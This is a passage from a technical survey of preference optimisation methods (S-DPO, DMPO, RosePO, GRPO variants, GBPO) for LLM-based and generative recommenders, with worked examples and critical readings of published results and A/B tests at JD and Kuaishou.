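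### One chosen film against several

A log contains thousands of possible negative items for every choice, but each DPO pair uses only one. Chen and colleagues extended DPO to use several negatives at once and called the result Softmax-DPO, or S-DPO.

They replace Bradley-Terry with the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by drawing items without replacement. An item with reward $r_i$ takes first place with probability proportional to $e^{r_i}$, and the same rule then fills second place from the items left over. Ines's log identifies only the film that came first, so Chen and colleagues add up the probabilities of all possible orders of the others. Those sum to one and drop out. With $y_1, \dots, y_K$ as the negatives, the loss is

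$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-DPO}} = -\log p, \qquad p = \frac{e^{\hat r(y_w)}}{e^{\hat r(y_w)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\hat r(y_j)}}.$$

With a single negative this is the DPO loss again. Here is a case with three, partway through training:

| Film | Implicit reward | $e^{\hat r}$ | Share of the downward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Twelve Monkeys* (chosen) | 0.5 | 1.65 | none |
| *Gattaca* | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.56 |
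| *Fargo* | −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| *Toy Story* | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The exponentials add up to 4.33, so $p$ is 1.65/4.33, or about 0.38, and the loss is about 0.97. The last column comes from the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,(1-p)\left[ \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x) \right], \qquad s_j = \frac{e^{\hat r(y_j)}}{\sum_k e^{\hat r(y_k)}}.$$

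The factor $1-p$, here 0.62, shrinks the step as the model learns to separate the chosen film from the rest. The shares $s_j$ divide the downward push among the negatives. *Gattaca*'s implicit reward is nearly as high as the chosen film's, so it gets about four times as much of the push as *Toy Story*. Recommender researchers call an item like *Gattaca* a hard negative. Because of the exponential, hard negatives receive most of the push without anyone selecting them beforehand.

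S-DPO measures a negative's hardness by its implicit reward, which is zero for every item at the start of preference training because the model and its reference are identical. The three negatives therefore get equal shares at first, even if the SFT model gave *Gattaca* a probability of 0.40 and *Toy Story* 0.001. Chen and colleagues note that the implicit reward equals the model's preference for an item when the reference model has no knowledge of recommendation. An SFT model does have some, and two later methods, RosePO and DynamicPO, instead use the model's actual probabilities to find hard negatives.

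### How much the comparison adds

Most later work builds on the S-DPO paper (NeurIPS 2024). Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B with SFT, then trained it for three more passes over the data with randomly drawn negatives and $\beta = 1$. The table shows how often each model picked the right item from about 20 candidates (HR@1).

| Method | Goodreads | LastFM | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaRA | 0.529 | 0.451 | 0.474 |
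| DPO, one negative | 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.495 |
| DPO, three negatives in separate pairs | 0.663 | 0.641 | 0.495 |
| S-DPO, three negatives | 0.666 | 0.648 | 0.526 |
| S-DPO, main result | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.526 |

S-DPO beats LLaRA, the strongest earlier system in the comparison, by 5 to 21 points. On Goodreads and LastFM, S-DPO gets most of that lead with a single negative. Going from one negative to three adds 1 to 3 points, and a 3-point difference on MovieLens is three users out of about 95. Splitting the three negatives into separate DPO pairs works almost as well on the two larger datasets, but S-DPO takes less compute because it scores the chosen title once instead of three times.

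The gap between S-DPO and LLaRA also overstates how much preference training contributed. With SFT alone, the original LLaMA-7B scored 0.598 on LastFM, far above LLaRA's 0.451. S-DPO with eight negatives then raised the score to 0.637.

The two LastFM scores may not come from the same test set. LLaRA's score of 0.4508 matches 55 out of 122, and 122 is a tenth of the 1,220 histories. The main S-DPO run gave valid answers in 99.92% of cases, which is possible only with more than a thousand cases.

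On LastFM, Mistral-7B scored 0.783 after SFT, 0.742 after DPO and 0.782 after S-DPO with eight negatives. This is an exception to Chen and colleagues' claim that S-DPO consistently outperformed SFT on other base models. On MovieLens, the same model did improve, from 0.421 after SFT to 0.495 after S-DPO.

Another group, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2024), reported less favourable results in *RosePO*, averaged over five runs with Llama-3-8B on MovieLens, Goodreads and Steam, a video game store. SFT alone scored 0.467, 0.517 and 0.511. DPO lowered all three scores, to 0.448, 0.509 and 0.467, and S-DPO scored within 0.005 of SFT on each dataset. These results don't strictly contradict those of Chen and colleagues, because Liao, Wu and colleagues updated all the model's weights and trained for one pass per stage, where Chen and colleagues used three for preference training. But the two sets of results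 make it hard to claim that comparing items reliably improves on a well-tuned SFT model.

Chen and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 on LastFM and found that low values reduced both accuracy and the share of valid answers. The model was forgetting what it had learned in SFT, including how to answer with a title from the list.

### When more negatives make things worse

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking*, proposed a different way to use several negatives. Their method, DMPO, averages the negatives' implicit rewards and puts the average into the ordinary DPO loss:

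$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \hat r(y_w) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \hat r(y_j) \right).$$

In the example above, the average is −0.27 and the DMPO loss is 0.38. If training then pushes *Toy Story* down from −1.0 to −4.0 and changes nothing else, the DMPO loss falls by more than half, to 0.16, although the model is no better at distinguishing *Twelve Monkeys* from *Gattaca*. The S-DPO loss falls only from 0.97 to 0.88.

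Bai and colleagues found no problems because they tested only up to about five negatives, where the gains had levelled off. They trained on only 100 examples. Their method, DMPO, reached an AUC of 0.70 on MovieLens, compared with 0.68 for TALLRec, which uses SFT alone. The scores were 0.67 and 0.58 on Amazon films, and 0.65 and 0.53 on Amazon games.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger numbers of negatives (rejected items) in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. On LastFM, DMPO's HR@1 rose from 0.622 with one negative to 0.633 with three, then fell to 0.585 with fifteen, even though the training loss kept falling. They call this "preference optimization collapse". MPPO, another method that uses several negatives, peaked at five and then declined more slowly. S-DPO kept improving up to nineteen negatives, with HR@1 rising from 0.639 to 0.675.

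Their explanation is that easy negatives outweigh the informative ones. After SFT, the model already gives most random items a much lower probability than the chosen one. DMPO weights all negatives equally, so most of each training step goes towards lowering those probabilities even further. In their measurements, the share of negatives that the model found at least as probable as the chosen item grew from 6.3% to 7.6% during DMPO training, when it should have shrunk. That increase is small, so it is weak evidence for the explanation. The pattern across methods is better evidence, since S-DPO, whose exponential weights reduce the influence of easy negatives, is the one that didn't collapse.

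The proposed remedy, DynamicPO, reselects the negatives at each step. If the model currently gives any negatives a higher probability than the chosen item, training uses only those. Otherwise, DynamicPO sorts the negatives into three clusters by probability and keeps the cluster with the highest probabilities. It keeps 3.4 negatives per example on average. It also lowers $\beta$ for the hardest negatives, letting the model move further from its reference on those items.

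With fifteen negatives on LastFM, adding DynamicPO raised DMPO's score from 0.585 to 0.666. Always keeping only the three most probable negatives was enough to reach 0.649, so most of the improvement comes from discarding easy negatives. Adding DynamicPO to S-DPO improved the score by less than one point on each of the three datasets.

### The film that nobody rejected

An item labelled "rejected" may be one the user never saw. A person comparing two chatbot replies has both on the screen, but Ines never compared *Twelve Monkeys* with *Gattaca*, and she may never have come across *Gattaca* on the service. The random negatives in the S-DPO experiments are as ambiguous as any other missing interaction in a log.

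A randomly chosen negative may be a film the user would enjoy. If Ines would enjoy one in ten of the films she has not watched, three random negatives will include at least one such film 27% of the time, and fifteen will include one 79% of the time. False labels are less common than this, because a label is false only if she would prefer the rejected film to *Twelve Monkeys*. A random film is usually a worse match than the one a person chose, so the comparison is right on average. Recommender researchers relied on this long before they used language models. Bayesian personalised ranking, a standard loss for conventional recommenders, also scores a chosen item against an unchosen one, and Chen and colleagues show that DPO has the same form.

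The averaging argument is much weaker for hard negatives. If a reasonably good model ranks an unseen film above the one Ines picked, she would quite possibly have liked it. S-DPO lowers the scores of such films the most, and DynamicPO specifically selects them. Hu and colleagues describe these cases as violations that training should correct. Their higher HR@1 scores don't show whether that is right, because HR@1 also counts *Gattaca* as a mistake.

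If the label "rejected" only means "less likely to be the next choice", *Gattaca* is a fair negative, since Ines watched something else, and the methods are sound as forecasting. But this reading doesn't support the claim that the model is learning what she prefers. The earlier recommender's influence also remains, and Gao and colleagues prove in the SPRec paper that DPO can strengthen the tilt towards items that are already common in the log.

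Better data on what users dislike would help. In their experiments, Bai and colleagues used as negatives items that the user had rated three stars or lower, so each one reflected an actual unfavourable opinion. Few services have enough ratings for this, however, and when Hu and colleagues later tested DMPO, their negatives were items the user had not interacted with.

Liao and colleagues address the problem directly. Their method, RosePO, attaches a doubt to every pair. SASRec, the conventional recommender, estimates how likely the user is to interact with the chosen item ($s_w$) and with the rejected one ($s_l$), and the estimated chance that the label is the wrong way round is

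$$\epsilon = \frac{e^{s_l}}{e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}}.$$

Writing $\Delta$ for the gap between the two implicit rewards, the loss becomes a weighted mix of the stated order and its reverse:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\epsilon) \log \sigma(\Delta) - \epsilon \log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

Ordinary DPO's loss always falls as $\Delta$ grows. This loss is lowest at $\Delta = s_w - s_l$, so training moves $\Delta$ towards the gap between SASRec's scores. If SASRec gives the chosen film, *Twelve Monkeys*, a probability of 0.6 and the rejected film, *Gattaca*, 0.3, then $\epsilon$ is 0.43 and the pair has little influence on training. If the rejected film is instead *Toy Story*, with a probability near zero, $\epsilon$ is 0.35. The doubt stays high even then because the scores are probabilities, which can differ by at most 1, so $\epsilon$ never falls below 0.27.

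SASRec was trained on the same kind of log and has the same gaps, although Liao and colleagues call it a "preference oracle". If the old system never showed *Gattaca* to people like Ines, SASRec will score the film too low for her, and RosePO will treat the false label as fairly reliable.

RosePO scored 0.505, 0.540 and 0.532 on the three datasets, 2 to 4 points above SFT. Estimating the doubt in each pair may explain little of that gain, because RPO, an existing variant of DPO, reached 0.501, 0.534 and 0.529 without any such estimate. RPO adds a term for keeping the chosen title probable, which guards against the problem described earlier, in which both titles lose probability together.

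### Comparing reasons as well as items

In *More Than What Was Chosen*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2026) question whether the item a user chose should be treated as the preferred one. For each user in five categories of Amazon reviews, they took the next recorded item and two random items that the user had not interacted with. A language model wrote a reason for recommending each item and scored, from 1 to 7, how well the recommendation fitted the user's history. These scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71. The higher-scoring random item beat the user's choice in 32 to 40% of cases.

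Park and colleagues conclude that choices are a noisy guide to what people want, since family members share accounts and promotions sway buyers. But the judge could equally be missing a good reason for a choice. Ines might buy a cartoon for her niece, or because she is tired of science fiction, and her choice would look incoherent. A model that learns to favour coherent choices may recommend more of what she already had.

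Their method, C-APO, trains on each item together with its reason. It ranks the user's choice $c$ first, the more coherent random item $h$ second and the less coherent item $e$ last. The Plackett-Luce probability of that full order is

$$\frac{e^{\hat r_c}}{e^{\hat r_c} + e^{\hat r_h} + e^{\hat r_e}} \cdot \frac{e^{\hat r_h}}{e^{\hat r_h} + e^{\hat r_e}}.$$

C-APO then multiplies each difference in reward by a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower when the coherence scores disagree with the order. A choice that looks out of character therefore changes the model less. C-APO's HR@1 was between 0.05 and 0.12 across the five categories, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 for S-DPO. The test still measured how well the models predicted the recorded choice, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that C-APO better captures what people want.

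Park and colleagues also ran a live test, which is rare in this literature. The South Korean telecoms company SK Telecom showed customers one recommendation with a written reason. Customers clicked on 15.0% of C-APO's recommendations and on 13.6% of those from an SFT model that also gave reasons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points. The SFT model had run for only about two weeks and had 6,500 views, compared with 79,500 for C-APO.

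The paper's main comparison is with a conventional machine-learning model, which is a weak baseline because it scored 9.3% while random recommendations scored 9.9%. The SFT model with reasons had already achieved most of the increase, so part of the increase may come from showing people a reason rather than from choosing better items.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for LLM-Enhanced Recommendation Systems*, apply DPO to text alone. A language model writes ten summaries of a user's tastes, and a conventional recommender uses each summary as extra input to rank items. The summary that gives the best ranking becomes the chosen answer, and the one that gives the worst becomes the rejected answer. This avoids the problem of unseen items because the software has compared the two summaries. However, the preference comes from the recommender, as the paper states,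 and a summary is chosen because it helps predict the logged data. On MovieLens, the system improved ranking scores by 1 to 3% over recommenders without summaries.

### "Human values" in RosePO

Liao and colleagues subtitled the 2024 version of RosePO *Aligning LLM-based Recommenders with Human Values*. They set out to build a "helpful and harmless" recommender. The phrase comes from chatbot research, where harmlessness includes refusing to assist with violence, but RosePO uses both words much more narrowly. A helpful recommender can tell the next item of interest from irrelevant ones, which they measure with hit ratio and NDCG. A harmless one is free of biases, and they test for two.

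Each aim corresponds to a way of choosing the rejected item. Take a user who likes romantic films and next watched *The Bridges of Madison County*:

- For helpfulness, RosePO rejects an item that the SFT model wrongly ranked above the right one, such as *Before Sunrise*.
- To stop the model from matching on surface meaning, it rejects the item whose text is most similar to the user's history, such as *Waterloo Bridge*.
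- To reduce popularity bias, it draws popular items more often, such as *Titanic*.

Mixing the three strategies cut the measured excess similarity to the user's history by about half on MovieLens and by about a quarter on the other two datasets, with no loss of accuracy. This is a useful engineering result, but nobody asked users what they valued, and a lower bias score isn't always better for them. On Goodreads, the SFT model already recommended books that were less popular than those in people's histories, scoring −0.26 on a scale where zero means equally popular. RosePO moved the score to −0.33, further from the users' own habits, and the paper counts this as an improvement.

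The later journal version of *RosePO*, by Liao, He and colleagues, has a new subtitle, *Customized Preference Alignment in LLM-Based Recommendation*. Its abstract presents the three strategies as examples of "customized preferences" and mentions "helpful and harmless" only as a hope for future services. The new wording describes the method more accurately. The developer does the customising by deciding which kind of item to reject, and a user who loves blockbusters cannot tell the system that *Titanic* would have been an acceptable recommendation.

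## Reinforcement learning on generated recommendations

In DPO, researchers choose the pairs before training begins. If *Toy Story* is the rejected film in one of Ines's pairs, it stays there even once the model rarely recommends it, and the pair then teaches the model very little. In reinforcement learning, the negatives come from the current model, which generates several recommendations for one history. A scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. As the model improves, its mistakes become more plausible, so the comparisons stay informative.

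Most of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning.

### One group of four candidates

Suppose the model generates four films for Ines, and the scoring rule gives 1 to the film in her log and 0 to any other. GRPO turns each reward $R_i$ into an advantage, which measures how candidate $i$ did compared with its group:

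$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Here the group size $G$ is 4, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Generated film | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| *Gattaca* | 0 | −0.58 |
| *Twelve Monkeys* | 1 | 1.73 |
| *Fargo* | 0 | −0.58 |
| *Toy Story* | 0 | −0.58 |

Every token in a title gets the title's advantage. If none of the four sampled films matches the logged film, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. This happens often, even in larger groups. If the model gives the logged film a probability of 3%, 16 independent samples will all miss it 61% of the time.

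Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the copy of the model that generated the candidates, and let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the current probability of token $t$ in title $y_i$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

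The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once training has made a token of *Twelve Monkeys* 20% more probable than it was at generation, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. For a miss, lowering the probability further does not increase the objective once the token has become 20% less probable. The last term penalises departures from the reference model, though some versions omit it.

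### What a "verifiable" reward verifies

In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the 0/1 score a verifiable reward and argue that it brings training closer to users' true preferences. The term comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is correct. In recommendation, the software checks only whether the generated title matches the logged one. The reward therefore has the log's gaps and biases, and *Gattaca* gets 0 even if Ines would have loved it.

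The 0/1 reward favours the most common choice more strongly than SFT does. For users with history $x$, the average reward is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, p_{\mathcal{D}}(y \mid x),$$

which is highest when the model puts all its probability on the item that the most people chose. If four times as many people watched *Twelve Monkeys* as *Gattaca*, an ideal SFT model would keep that ratio, but a model that maximised only the average reward would recommend *Twelve Monkeys* every time. The penalty for leaving the reference model and the division by the standard deviation both soften this tendency in GRPO.

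Developers can also score candidates with another model, usually a ranker trained on clicks or purchases, instead of checking for a match with the logged item. This gives a training signal even when every candidate in a group misses, but the reward is then a prediction. Tan and colleagues tried this on Amazon's industrial products, using scores from SASRec, a conventional recommender. HR@10 was 0.089, compared with 0.171 for the 0/1 reward. Rewarding textual similarity to the logged item gave 0.059. In both cases the reward kept rising during training while accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. The comparison favours the 0/1 reward, because the test also counts matches with the logged item.

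### Rare hits and repeated candidates

A recommender has far fewer valid outputs than a chatbot, so repeated sampling often produces the same title. Sampling *Gattaca* four times gives no more training signal than sampling four different incorrect recommendations. Tan and colleagues' method, ReRe, replaces random sampling with constrained beam search, which keeps the most probable partial titles at each step and discards any that match no item. This produces a group of 16 different, real items.

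On the industrial products, HR@10 was 0.145 with ordinary sampling and 0.171 with beam search. Generating 50% more candidates and keeping a varied subset gave 0.154. GRPO's derivation assumes that candidates are sampled according to the model's probabilities. Beam search breaks this assumption, so the argument for using it depends on empirical results like these.

ReRe also penalizes misses more heavily the higher the model ranked them. Each miss gets a penalty proportional to $1/\log(k+1)$, where $k$ is its place in the model's own ranking, and the penalties in a group add up to 1. Suppose the model ranked the four films in the order of the table above. *Gattaca*, *Fargo* and *Toy Story* then get penalties of 0.52, 0.26 and 0.22, and their advantages become −0.88, −0.44 and −0.38, while *Twelve Monkeys* has an advantage of 1.70. In a group with no hit, the printed formula would raise the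 probability of the films the model ranked lowest, with no evidence that the user wanted them, so the software should skip such groups.

The ranking penalty improved the order of the results more than the number of hits. On industrial products, NDCG@10 rose from 0.122 to 0.126 and HR@10 stayed at 0.171. The penalty is largest for the film that the model ranks highest among those missing from the user's record, which is the same difficulty that hard negatives raise in DPO.

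Tan and colleagues compared ReRe with other methods by ranking whole catalogues of 3,685 to 11,251 items, mostly using a small language model with half a billion weights. On Amazon toys, ReRe's HR@10 was 0.113, against 0.094 for the best alternative. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, it was 0.0499 against 0.0492, a difference of about seven hits in 9,638 cases. The comparison may understate S-DPO's accuracy, because Tan and colleagues ran it with $\beta = 0.1$. Chen and colleagues had found that low values of $\beta$ reduced accuracy, and 0.1 was the lowest they tried.

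Reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning gave the best results on both Amazon datasets but scored only 0.041 on Yelp. Tan and colleagues suggest that local businesses rarely appear in pretraining text, so the untuned model had learned little about them.

### Credit within a list, and several right answers

A conversational recommender may write a list of 20 titles in one reply. If the third title is good and the rest are poor, ordinary GRPO gives all 20 the same advantage, so training reinforces the poor ones too. Rank-GRPO, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, compares lists position by position. For list $g$ and position $k$,

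$$A_k^g = \frac{R_k^g - \bar{R}_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\bar{R}_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards at that position across the group. Suppose the model writes eight lists and only one has a correct title in third place. That title gets an advantage of 2.65, the third titles in the other lists get −0.38, and positions where no list has a hit give no signal.

The correct titles in this work come from Reddit, where people ask for suggestions such as thoughtful science fiction with little action. A request in the main dataset has 5.3 responders on average, and 88% of the titles are suggested by just one person each. Rank-GRPO makes a separate training example from each responder's answer. A list that includes *Gattaca* therefore scores well against the reply that named *Gattaca* but badly against the reply that named *Contact*. Li and colleagues calculate that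 the choice of responder accounts for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of comparisons, no list gets any reward.

ReMaRk rewards a title if any responder named it and samples each request equally often. This cuts the share of comparisons with no signal to 12%. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, ReMaRk needed 25 to 53% of the training steps to match the validation recall that Rank-GRPO reached after 2,000 steps. When both methods were trained for 2,000 steps, the smallest model's 20 titles included 22.5% of a responder's suggestions with ReMaRk, compared with 21.0% with Rank-GRPO.

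Most of this benefit is faster training. When Li and colleagues trained ReMaRk and Rank-GRPO until neither improved, the remaining difference on the film data was 0.1 to 0.8 points, and only the 0.8-point difference was statistically significant. They also had two other language models compare the lists without seeing the Reddit replies. After 2,000 training steps with a nine-billion-weight recommender, these judges chose ReMaRk's lists in 56% and 58% of cases. With a four-billion-weight recommender trained until it stopped improving, they chose the two methods' lists about equally often.

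ReMaRk can't be applied directly to Ines's log, which has one next choice and no other responders. The Reddit data also measure something different from a viewing log, because a list scores well if it contains what other people suggested, whether or not the person who asked watched any of it.

### Why pushing misses down destabilises training

In the group of four, one film has a positive advantage and three have negative ones. The negative updates cause most of the instability. To see why, consider how the model produces a probability for each possible next token $j$. It computes a number $z_j$, called a logit, and sets

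$$\pi_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \pi_k}{\partial z_j} = \pi_k\big(\mathbb{1}[j=k] - \pi_j\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j=k]$ is 1 if $j$ is the generated token $k$ and 0 otherwise. Zheng and colleagues use this derivative to compare GRPO with several related methods. Since $\rho = \pi_k / \pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is fixed, the gradient of the GRPO loss, wherever clipping has not set it to zero, is

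$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = A\,\rho\,\big(\pi_j - \mathbb{1}[j=k]\big).$$

When $A$ is negative, a training step lowers the logit of the generated token and raises every other logit in proportion to its token's probability. The most likely of the other tokens gains the most probability, and less likely tokens can lose probability even though the model did not generate them. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. The table shows the effect of one large step, with $A\rho$ times the learning rate equal to −1, on four possible codes for an item.

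| Code | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite, valid | 0.900 | 0.966 |
| Another valid code | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Generated miss, valid | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| Code that matches no item | 0.010 | 0.004 |

The step reduces the generated miss from four times as likely as the invalid code to only 1.5 times as likely, and more such steps can erase the difference. This matters when a service requests 50 candidates, because most of them come from the less likely codes. If the generated miss is the most likely code, the probability it loses goes to the other codes, which can include invalid ones.

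The update can also be very large. Its size for the generated token is $|A|\,\rho\,(1-\pi_k)$. For a hit, clipping stops the update once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, and the factor $1-\pi_k$ shrinks it as the token becomes more probable. For a miss, clipping acts only when $\rho$ falls below $1-\epsilon$, so it does not limit a large $\rho$. If a code had a probability of 0.001 when the model generated it, and training on other users' histories has since raised that to 0.05, $\rho$ is 50. Such drift is possible because many items share codes and because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ may be out of date. Zheng and colleagues refreshed it only once per pass through the data.

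Kuaishou's OneRec team limits the ratio with early-clipped GRPO, or ECPO. It replaces $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with

$$\pi'_{\text{old}} = \max\left(\pi_{\text{old}},\ \frac{\text{sg}(\pi_\theta)}{1+\epsilon+\delta}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number and sg means that the software treats the quantity as a constant when it computes the gradient. The ratio can then never exceed $1+\epsilon+\delta$.

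Gradient-bounded policy optimisation (GBPO), the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, drops clipping. Writing $p$ for the current probability of the generated token, its loss and denominator are

$$\ell = -A\,\frac{p}{d}, \qquad d = \begin{cases} \max(\pi_{\text{old}},\ \text{sg}(p)) & \text{if } A \ge 0, \\ \max(\pi_{\text{old}},\ 1-\text{sg}(p)) & \text{if } A < 0. \end{cases}$$

The size of the gradient on the generated token is $|A|\,p(1-p)/d$. For a hit, $d$ is at least $p$, so the gradient is at most $|A|(1-p)$. For a miss, $d$ is at least $1-p$, so the gradient is at most $|A|\,p$. The update therefore shrinks toward zero as the model's probability for a hit approaches 1 or its probability for a miss approaches 0.

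The table shows each rule applied to a miss with an advantage of −0.58, using $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$. It omits the averaging over tokens and candidates.

| Method | Code still at probability 0.001 | Code risen from 0.001 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.58 | 27 |
| ECPO | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| GBPO | 0.0006 | 0.03 |

ECPO removes the extreme case but still makes a large update to a code that is already very unlikely. GBPO reduces both updates. The main GBPO experiments used a version with a weaker guarantee, which applies one denominator to a whole item, based on the geometric mean of its code probabilities. For a three-code item and a token probability of 0.001, the bound on a negative update is about 110 times as high as in the token-by-token version.

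Zheng and colleagues trained a small generative recommender on Amazon and Steam data, using rewards from a frozen ranker. They counted a run as collapsed if validation HR@10 fell more than 0.02 below its best value. On Steam, GRPO and four related methods collapsed in all three of their runs, while GBPO never did. In the Amazon runs, drops in accuracy coincided with spikes in the size of negative updates relative to positive ones. GPPO, one of the four related methods, collapsed within the first pass unless the researchers multiplied its negative updates by 0.01, which is further evidence that those updates cause the collapse.

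GBPO's advantage in accuracy is less clear. Runs that collapsed are scored by their best checkpoint before the collapse. On Steam, GSPO, another relative of GRPO, reached an HR@10 of 0.091 and GBPO reached 0.090, up from 0.076 after SFT. Zheng and colleagues also trained a model to copy the frozen ranker's preferences over the candidates, without reinforcement learning. In single runs on the three Amazon datasets, this method and GBPO each led on six of the twelve scores. Much of the gain over SFT may therefore come from the ranker's knowledge rather than from reinforcement learning.

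### JD's GenRec

*GenRec* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender system for the home page of the Chinese shopping app JD. The system starts from Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model, and identifies each product by a semantic ID made of three codes. It merges the three codes of each item in a user's history into one vector to shorten the input.

During SFT, the target is a whole page of products, starting with what the customer ordered, then what they clicked, then what the page displayed. This gave an HR@10 of 0.446, compared with 0.367 for LC-Rec, which trains on one next item at a time. But because the target includes displayed products, the model also learns directly to reproduce what the previous system showed.

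For reinforcement learning, a preference model gives each generated product a score between 0 and 1. Zou and colleagues found that GenRec could earn reward for real products that had little to do with the customer, such as a phone case for someone shopping for running shoes. They added a gate that sets the reward to zero unless a relevance score $s_i$ passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$r_i = \mathbb{1}[s_i > \tau] \cdot r_i^{\text{pref}}.$$

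The paper doesn't explain how to calculate $s_i$, so other researchers can't reproduce the gate from it. A product that the customer clicked or ordered automatically gets the highest reward in its group, which lets several products count as correct. The full method, GRPO-SR, also adds an SFT loss on the clicked and ordered products.

| Training | HR@50 | Preference score at 1 | Invalid items |
|---|---|---|---|
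| SFT | 0.719 | 0.103 | 4.96% |
| GRPO | 0.725 | 0.118 | 6.03% |
| GRPO-SR | 0.744 | 0.121 | 2.68% |
| GRPO without the gate | 0.698 | 0.105 | 1.75% |
| GRPO-SR without the gate | 0.702 | 0.107 | 1.96% |

Plain GRPO increased the share of invalid items, as expected from the squeezing effect. Adding the SFT loss more than halved that share, probably because the loss keeps raising the probability of real products' codes. Without the gate, invalid items became even rarer, but the model found fewer of the products that customers chose. Zou and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. The preference scores don't fit that interpretation well. A model that had learned to exploit the preference model should score higher on it, but the ungated versions scored lower than the gated ones.

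In a month-long A/B test with 10% of traffic for each version, the SFT model raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3% over JD's existing system, while GRPO-SR raised them by 9.5% and 8.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came before reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues report that the gains over the existing system were statistically significant, but they do not report whether the difference between the two new versions was. They also report 16% more clicks and 13% more transactions for less popular products. JD has since deployed GRPO-SR fully. The test did not measure whether customers were happier with what they bought.

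### When to trust a ranker's score

*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the GenRec researchers, examines when a ranker's score is good enough to train on. The researchers had the language model generate 50 candidates for each history, then compared where the model and the ranker placed the logged product. On average, the ranker placed it only half a place higher, at 15.3 instead of 15.8. With 128 candidates, the ranker placed it slightly lower than the model did.

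The ranker seemed much more useful in hard cases, where the model had placed the logged product outside its top third. The product's average position in these cases improved from 30.1 to 18.7, but part of this gain comes from how Xu and colleagues selected the cases. Because they chose products that the model had ranked badly, even a random order of the 50 products would have improved the average to about 25. The ranker itself therefore contributed closer to seven places than eleven.

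Their method, AdaGRPO, always applies the SFT loss and adds the GRPO loss only for selected histories:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}, \qquad \alpha \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 only when the case is hard for the model and the ranker passes a check. The ranker must place the logged product in its top third and five products generated for other customers in its bottom tenth. They thus trust the ranker when it agrees with the log. If a customer's purchase was a poor choice and the ranker correctly preferred something else, AdaGRPO would ignore the ranker and train on the purchase.

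| Training, final checkpoint | HR@10 | Invalid items |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| GRPO | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| GRPO with SFT loss throughout | 11.06% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO | 11.63% | 0.27% |

GRPO alone increased the ranker's scores but made the recommendations less accurate. AdaGRPO reached 12.18% at its best checkpoint before declining. Its lead over GRPO with the SFT loss at the end of training is uncertain. The overall results show a gap of 0.57 points, but the averages across five equally large groups of test cases, divided by difficulty, are 10.71% and 10.66%, a gap of only 0.05 points. Xu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

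In an A/B test on the live service, AdaGRPO increased product page views by 0.43% and time spent by 0.23%, both statistically significant. GRPO with a constant SFT loss had no significant effect on either measure, but that test ran in earlier weeks against a different control group, so the two results don't establish which method is better.

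## What deployed systems reward and measure

A company that deploys a generative recommender has to decide which user reactions to reward in training and which to count as success in an A/B test. Kuaishou has described both choices in unusual detail in its papers on OneRec, its short-video recommender.

OneRec is a generative recommender that is not based on an LLM. The team trained both main versions, V1 and V2, from scratch on behaviour logs, although a pretrained image and text model helps produce the videos' semantic IDs. The results still show what such rewards lead to, and a developer could apply the same rewards to a pretrained language model.

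### One score from many reactions

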